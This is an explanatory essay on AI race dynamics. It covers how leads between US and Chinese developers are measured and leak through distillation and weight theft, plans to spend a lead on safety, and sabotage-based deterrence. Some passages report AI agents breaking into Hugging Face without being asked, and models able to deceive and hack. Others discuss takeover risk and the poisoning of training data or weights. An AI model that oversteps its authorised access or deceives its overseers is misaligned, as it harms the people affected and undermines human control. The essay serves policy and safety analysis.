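# What AI safety strategists conclude from short, leaky leads between rival AI developers

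## How leads between AI developers are measured and how they leak

The companies building the most capable AI systems are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and in China they include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. People who work on AI safety care who is ahead, and by how much, because the leading developer can in principle slow down without losing its place. It can test a model for longer before using it, or move researchers to alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and being able to tell that it does). It has less time for this if a rival is close behind or can copy its work. Safety strategists largely agree that the leads of 2026 are short and that they leak, but they draw different conclusions. Some would guard the lead and use the time for safety work, some expect states to deter each other with threats of sabotage, and some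 want the rivals to slow down together.

### What a lead is

A lead is the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the front-runner's current capability. Nobody can observe this time because it lies in the future. Analysts usually publish how long ago the front-runner had the rival's current capability, which is easier to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the first measure the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap.

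A front-runner's lead is the time its rival needs to reach the front-runner's current level, while the backward-looking gap is the time since the front-runner passed the rival's current level. The two are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate. If the front-runner is G points ahead on some scale of capability and gains a points a year while the rival gains b, the backward-looking gap is G/a years and the lead is G/b years. For example, if the front-runner is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year while the rival gains 10, it passed the rival's current level six months ago but has a lead of one year.

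Published estimates also compare only public models, while laboratories have others they have not released. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, and the delay can be longer. According to scaling01's reconstruction of the dates, Anthropic's staff had a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it for restricted use on 7 April and released a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, three and a half months after staff first had Mythos Preview, though the February version may have differed from the later one. The gap between two laboratories is therefore the gap between their public models, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the rival does. If a rival's public models are five months behind and it holds its models back for one month,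 a leader that holds its own back for three and a half months is seven and a half months ahead.

How much Mythos Preview mattered is disputed. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* argues for the claim in its title but also gives two reasons for doubt. Anthropic may tune its models towards its own internal benchmarks, and an unusually large training run may have produced a jump that later models will not repeat.

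### Where the gaps stand

The longest series comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap staying between four and 14 months.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it published later that month. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a sense in Washington that the lead had shrunk from months to weeks. Whether it had depends on the test. On an index of mostly practical tasks by the firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, which gives more weight to hard benchmarks,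 it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Both figures are backward-looking. In a forward-looking estimate, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on about 23 December 2026, some 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, gives scores on Epoch's index of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Converting that five-point gap into months requires assuming a pace of progress, and the results are rough. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace five points equal a little over four months. It also found that in early 2026 an average gap of eight points between closed and open-weight models corresponded to a lag of only four months. At that faster pace, five points equal two and a half months.

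Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly ran two hacking tests on Kimi K3, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second was a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the two bodies call the results preliminary.

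Their text doesn't state the gap in months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire read it as about six months, and put China six to eight months behind overall. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI had just made its own estimate by a more explicit method. It matched each open-weight model to the closed model that performed about equally well and counted the time between their release dates. By this measure, the best open-weight models before Kimi K3, all of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

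The evidence since July is mixed. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September Kimi K3 had slipped from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking as American companies released new models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record, though a percentage difference in test scores does not translate into time. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said that chip controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A gap of four to eight months is a fair summary for public models, though the gap is well below that range on some everyday tasks.

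The leading American companies are much closer to each other. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded March scores of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Under the usual Elo formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth means voters would prefer the top model about 53 times in 100. In July, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released 30 days apart, scored 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A company that stopped alone for three months would probably lose first place to an American competitor before a Chinese one caught up.

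### How leads leak

A leak is any route by which a front-runner's ideas, outputs or models reach a rival without the front-runner's consent or benefit.

Ideas spread most easily. A rival can learn which approach works from a paper, a product launch or a rumour, and sometimes the most valuable thing it learns is that the approach works at all. The rival still needs its own chips, data and engineers, so this route takes months. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change in training method. How much OpenAI's example or gossip about its methods shortened DeepSeek's work is a guess. Ideas also spread from China to the United States. One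 published technique in Kimi K3's design matches the performance of a standard model with 20 percent less training computation, and American engineers can read about it.

Staff who change employers can tell the new one, within their first week, things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, how to keep a large training run stable, and what the old employer plans next. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so companies there hire from each other freely, although trade-secret law forbids people to take documents with them. In the best-documented cases, people took documents anyway. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. There is no such record of what researchers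 pass on from memory, and nobody outside the companies can say how many months it is worth.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes a leak when a company does it with a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service, often through false accounts. In one small example of distillation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

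The alleged campaigns are far larger. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By October, SCSP had added a later disclosure about Alibaba, bringing the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million of these in about six weeks, or about 640,000 a day. Copying can also start quickly. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and SCSP presents them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

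The most contested question about leaks is how much distillation narrows the gap between US and Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Fedasiuk expects that ending the practice would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and SCSP concedes that no one can tell from benchmark scores which gains were copied and which the developers made themselves.

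By the autumn of 2026, American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, which brought the evidence closer to a test of how much it helped their rivals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Z.ai missed a November date for its next flagship model partly because of these defences. That suggests the copied material had been helping Z.ai. The evidence is thin, because the sources are anonymous and a new American rule on overseas computing power, which took effect the same month, may also have contributed to the delay. Distillation requires access to a model, so a model that its developer never offers to customers cannot leak this way.

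Theft of the weights transfers the most. The thief gets the whole model at once, without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. The victim loses its lead that day and can regain it only by building something better, though the thief still needs enough advanced chips to run the model at scale.

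The public examples of leaked or stolen AI technology are a few years old and less serious than what strategists fear. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. The White House's accusations against Moonshot in July 2026 concern banned chips and copied outputs, not a stolen file. State theft of a leading model, which drives the plot of the scenario *AI 2027*, is so far only suspected and planned for.

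Much of that planning uses a scale from a 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND. The scale defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations, and RAND judged that no company could yet reach it.

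### What a month is worth

A lead of a few months can mean a small or large gap in capability, depending on how fast the frontier moves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the best-known yardstick for this, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, a front-runner that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival can.

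In March 2025 the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every seven months, a figure that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later reproduced. In November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for the skills used in AI research. At that rate, a six-month lead is a factor of 3.2 in time horizon. scaling01 had earlier used a doubling time of about four months for software engineering, at which the same lead is a factor of 2.8.

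| Lead | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

At the newer pace, if the front-runner's model can manage a task that takes a person 24 hours, a rival six months behind can manage one that takes about seven and a half. A six-month lead now gives roughly the same advantage as a one-year lead did in early 2025. This calculation assumes that the rival follows the same curve with a delay. METR's tasks are largely software, so the ratios may not hold for every kind of work, and a model that handles tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as useful. Sometimes a ratio cannot express the difference, as with the browser attacks that Kimi K3 could not complete at all.

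Because AI capabilities are advancing faster than they were in 2025, a stolen model or a well-run distillation campaign that saves a rival three months now gives that rival more capability than it would have then. A front-runner that pauses for three months also gives up more.

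## Guarding a lead and spending it on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for guarding a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought American laboratories protected their work so badly that they were practically handing it to China, and he wanted them to lock down both their model weights and the research ideas behind them. His reasons were partly military, but he also thought the leader might need to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage of AI development, which would be possible with a lead of a year or two but not a month or two. Good security keeps rivals from shortening the lead, which gives the leader time to slow or stop its work on capabilities while safety research catches up.

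### How much time each plan provides

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, ranked strategies by how much political will they require and roughly estimated the time available for safety work, which decreases with less political will.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
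| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | Almost none |

He put a Plan E below these, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and the gap between them reflects more than time, because a world that could agree on Plan A would also put more money and care into safety. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and managers of AI companies matter most. Plan C is also the one that fits the leads of 2026, with Chinese public models four to eight months behind American ones.

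### Spending a lead of a few months

In 2026 Greenblatt and a co-author drafted a roadmap, which they describe as work in progress, for a company in Plan C. They assume that a responsible company is ahead, that its managers will accept sacrifices such as slowing down for several months, and that a rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months.

By default, the authors would have the company keep improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over AI research, including safety research, if people could trust them with it. The company would then stop improving general capabilities and work on making the systems trustworthy. Waiting until then makes each month of the pause more productive, because the AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. If they tripled its speed, for instance, a four-month pause would yield as much as a year of unaided work. The authors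 think going further before pausing would add danger without adding much research, because people would still have to understand and check the results.

The pause ends when the company hands over to the AI systems, which then build their own successors and make the strategic decisions. The authors want the company to save part of its lead for afterward, because the AI systems will need time to make each successor trustworthy, and a rival that skips this work could overtake them. For example, a company with a six-month lead might pause for four months and keep the other two.

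A longer lead would let a company pause earlier as well. The authors also consider a company that stops for good, lets its rivals pass and gives them its safety research. The authors think this may turn out, in hindsight, to have been the right choice. But the rivals might not use the research, and chief executives would resist the idea.

Greenblatt and his co-author write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because the company has too little time and will sometimes have to go ahead at substantial risk. They offer the plan as the best use of limited resources, but expect companies to act less reasonably in practice.

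### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) proposes that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which would move them from Plan C's range into Plan B's. The essay describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the US government has stopped chip smuggling, stopped Chinese companies from using banned chips in foreign data centres and curbed distillation, so China doesn't match the abilities of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US government has not acted, and Chinese models are level with American ones or a few months behind.

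Most of the essay is about repression and military power, but it also makes a safety argument. It says that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead is large. The essay argues for having a lead of 12 to 24 months but leaves open how to use it, and does not propose that developers devote any particular share of that time to safety.

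Four months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, points out that in January Amodei had thought this impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He wrote that it had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

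His proposal is pacing: companies keep training models but slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now that models can deceive and hack, he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

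1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

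The first step does not slow anything by itself, and Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral measures modest. At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that improves later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that this period could grow. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

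Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate today's from the dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals overstate the real delay, because a company can use its previous model for research while it waits.

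Amodei still rejects a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

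Anthropic's rule for pausing also takes rivals into account. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The 2023 version committed it to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever others did. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that a new version had replaced this promise with one to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The stated reason was that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. American competitors are only about a month apart, so Anthropic could lose its lead soon after it began to pause, and the promise to delay would then no longer apply.

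### Is slowing down a gift to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race in two ways and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances at both. One way is to reach superintelligence first, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other is to supply the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible with an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

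The most detailed reply is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He defines pacing as running AI research below its top speed while continuing to put AI to use, so the country would not have to give up customers. He thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so an American laboratory could spend twice as much computing power on research as its Chinese counterpart, progress about 1.4 times as fast, and still have over 40 percent of its total left for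 safety and security.

Parrack adds that rushing can itself cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Aschenbrenner wanted strong security so that the leader would have room to slow down. Parrack instead wants the leader to slow down so that it has time to improve its security, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight.

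The American advantage in computing power looks large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But American computing power is split among several competing companies, while China might pool its own in a single project, an objection that Parrack considers. The advantage also depends on export controls. The blogger Scott Alexander defends safety rules on similar grounds in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that such rules add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs, while export policy could put the American advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. His estimate covers laws that mainly require companies to publish information about their models and safety plans, and waiting 60 to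 90 days after every new model would cost far more.

Other critics doubt that a lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

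Anthropic has one concrete answer, from computer security. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed those bugs. The Firefox result is good evidence that a lead of a few months can matter in hacking, but weak evidence about the wider military balance. Bauschard's point about control is a reason to use a lead to work on safety instead of only extending it.

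### Would rivals catch up if the leader slowed?

How much a leader gives up by slowing down depends most on how fast rivals would progress if it gave them less to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that this cannot be inferred from current estimates of the gap. They consider a case in which American companies slow down together without a deal with China, and they divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, staff returning from American companies, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy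 to stop.

If much of China's AI progress derives from American models, the United States would lose little of its lead by slowing down. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, notes that American AI leaders warn that China will overtake them if they slow down, but also say that Chinese companies keep up by copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation. It also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while still developing them at nearly full speed internally. That would protect their lead, but it would not help with recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

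Greenblatt and his co-author make the same point in their roadmap. They think an early slowdown has almost no downside if American security is poor and China progresses mainly through leaked models and methods. In that case, they suggest that American companies go only as fast as China would by itself, which gives the companies the most time before the dangerous stage. This only works if the American companies slow down together, because otherwise one of them would overtake whichever company slowed.

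*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives reasons to think the homegrown part is larger. Developers mostly use copied answers to give a model a basic grasp of a task. The big gains come later, when the model attempts problems that a program can check and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write the starter answers, and they copy mainly because copying is cheaper. If this is right, losing access to American outputs would slow them at first, then matter less as they built their own supply. A short American slowdown would therefore be safer than a long one.

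How far a leader falls behind during a pause depends on how much of its rival's progress comes from copying. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival, both normally progress at the same constant rate, and the leader stops for 12 months. The rival can copy until it catches up, and then it can advance only through its own work. All three kinds of rival in the table catch up after six months. In the remaining six, a fully independent rival pulls six months ahead, one that owes half its pace to copying pulls three months ahead, and one that only copies stays level. If the rival steals the leader's weights on the first day of the pause, it catches up at once and has the full 12 months to pull ahead.

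| Rival | Position after 12 months | Position if it steals the weights on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| Owes half its pace to copying | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Only copies | Level | Level |

Under these assumptions, the leader can stop for up to six months without losing first place to any of these rivals, provided that nobody steals its weights. After the leader resumes, a rival that only copies has to wait for new material, so the old gap opens again, while a fully independent rival keeps whatever it gained. As a middle course, the leader could match the rival's pace. Against the rival that copies half, it would run at half speed for the 12 months and end exactly level instead of three months behind, having made six months' progress.

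Real rates would change over time. A stolen model could speed up the rival's research, which makes the figures for theft too low. If Parrack's estimate is right and the leader resumes at 1.9 times its rival's pace, it would make up a six-month deficit in just under seven months. But his estimate assumes both developers have equally good models, and a rival that was ahead would have better AI systems helping with its research.

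Nobody has yet measured how much of China's pace in AI comes from its own work. *America First* proposes tracking what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from public American models. Anthropic's six-week delay will not show this, because OpenAI and Google are still releasing models that rivals can copy.

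## Deterrence by espionage and sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that rivals would not let a leader use its lead, although plans to guard a lead assume that they will. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They argued that a state close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals into sabotaging it, and that the prospect of sabotage should keep states from pursuing superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers.

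### The argument and the ladder

The argument starts from the danger a state faces when a rival approaches superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even ones that disable nuclear arsenals. If it loses control, the system endangers the whole world. Because the state is in danger either way, the rival's promises of good intentions do not help it.

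A state watching a rival's AI project can use spies to learn about it and hackers, agents or missiles to disable it. A government planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it has little reason to begin. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI powers are already in this position and that the deterrence needs no treaty to take effect.

The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. If that made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. An accompanying article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says a recursion would give the first nation to have one "an expanding lead".

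A state that wanted to stop such a project could climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Espionage, to learn what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or weights so that the model turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which the authors regard as a last resort and probably unnecessary.
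5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors present this as what states would do under threat, and say that they are not calling for attacks.

### What the spies have to find out

Every rung above the first depends on espionage. "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that a rival's intelligence services can find out, early enough to act, that a project exists, what it is trying to build, roughly how close it is and which parts to attack.

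*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a secret crash project would be discovered. Frontier AI needs very large data centres, which draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Burying them would take years and leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, on the grounds that China would notice it and would not wait quietly for the result.

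The threat of sabotage would fail if a project stayed hidden until it was too late for a rival to act. Suspicion of a hidden project could be almost as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to attack early or by mistake. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

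This explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage would not restrain, without asking for security that could keep out a superpower. They call that level of security implausible, and their scheme works better without it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue level 5 security, the top of RAND's scale, which is close to the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

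Security that stops criminals but lets in intelligence services is hard to get right, because a spy who can read a laboratory's plans may also be able to copy its weights. Every government that holds a copy then has to keep it from rogue actors too. Such theft is likely. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, although the players were not real governments. Inspections could show a rival what a data centre is doing without giving it the model, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will move from spying to inspections over time.

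### What the authors conclude about leads

In this view, a state cannot count on keeping a lead, or on its rivals letting it exploit one. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which keeps advanced chips and dangerous models away from rogue actors, and with competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Competitiveness also supports deterrence, because a state that has fallen hopelessly behind is the most tempted to start a preventive war.

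The short leads of recent years are an objection to this. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written while they were at the think tank IAPS, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal a model. If China can stay that close, no American superintelligence would dominate it, so it has no need to risk a war by sabotaging American projects.

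Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The arithmetic supports them if the recursion is fast enough. If it cut the doubling time of AI time horizons from 3.6 months to one, and the rival followed the same curve six months later, the leader's time horizons would be 64 times as long as the rival's, instead of 3.2 times. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper adds that stealing the weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap. On that reading, leaks reduce the danger of war. Delaney cautions that China might have too little computing power to keep up even with the same models.

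### Can a state see the danger coming?

Within a month of the paper's release, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a critique warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restated the critique in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

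In *Refining MAIM* (2025), which he wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that the argument is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can make that threat credibly only if it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, which requires the inspections. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but the rival would treat that as blackmail. Abecassis adds that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that models gain abilities after training, when people connect them to new tools.

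Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that states already have strong reasons to spy on foreign AI projects, and that technical checks on the location and use of chips could improve visibility. The first point is fair, but MAIM depends more on good intelligence than an ordinary race does, because its benefit comes from acting at the right moment. Even the gap between public models is hard to measure, as the conflicting estimates for Kimi K3 showed. A spy inside a laboratory would learn more than benchmarks reveal, but would still have to judge how close the laboratory was to something nobody had built before.

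The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a war. The paper's defenders propose the recursion as a red line and say that thousands of AI systems doing research without people would be noticeable. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little margin, because the systems might go from acceptable work to a decisive weapon faster than a government could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the process taking months to years.

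"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Vague threats can clearly deter sudden, visible acts, but they are less effective against gradual ones, and the automation of research has been gradual so far. The speed-up that alarmed Amodei came while people were still involved in the work.

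### How much time would sabotage buy?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept going more slowly. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

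The RAND critics also concluded that if sabotage can at worst end a state's AI project, the state may as well pursue it, since it would lose about as much by giving up voluntarily.

A formula for a nuclear first strike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how strong the threat would have to be. Applied to a bid for superintelligence, it makes the bid worthwhile only if the prize V is greater than

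(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the up-front cost, π is the chance that the bid succeeds and D is the extra damage the state suffers if it fails. Suppose the prize is worth ten times the cost. If saboteurs destroy only the project, D is zero, and they have to push the chance of success below 10% to make the bid a bad one. If failure also brings punishment worth ten times the cost, pushing it below 55% is enough. This is Abecassis's worry in numbers. Sabotage that is far from certain can deter only with the help of wider punishment, and that means a greater risk of war.

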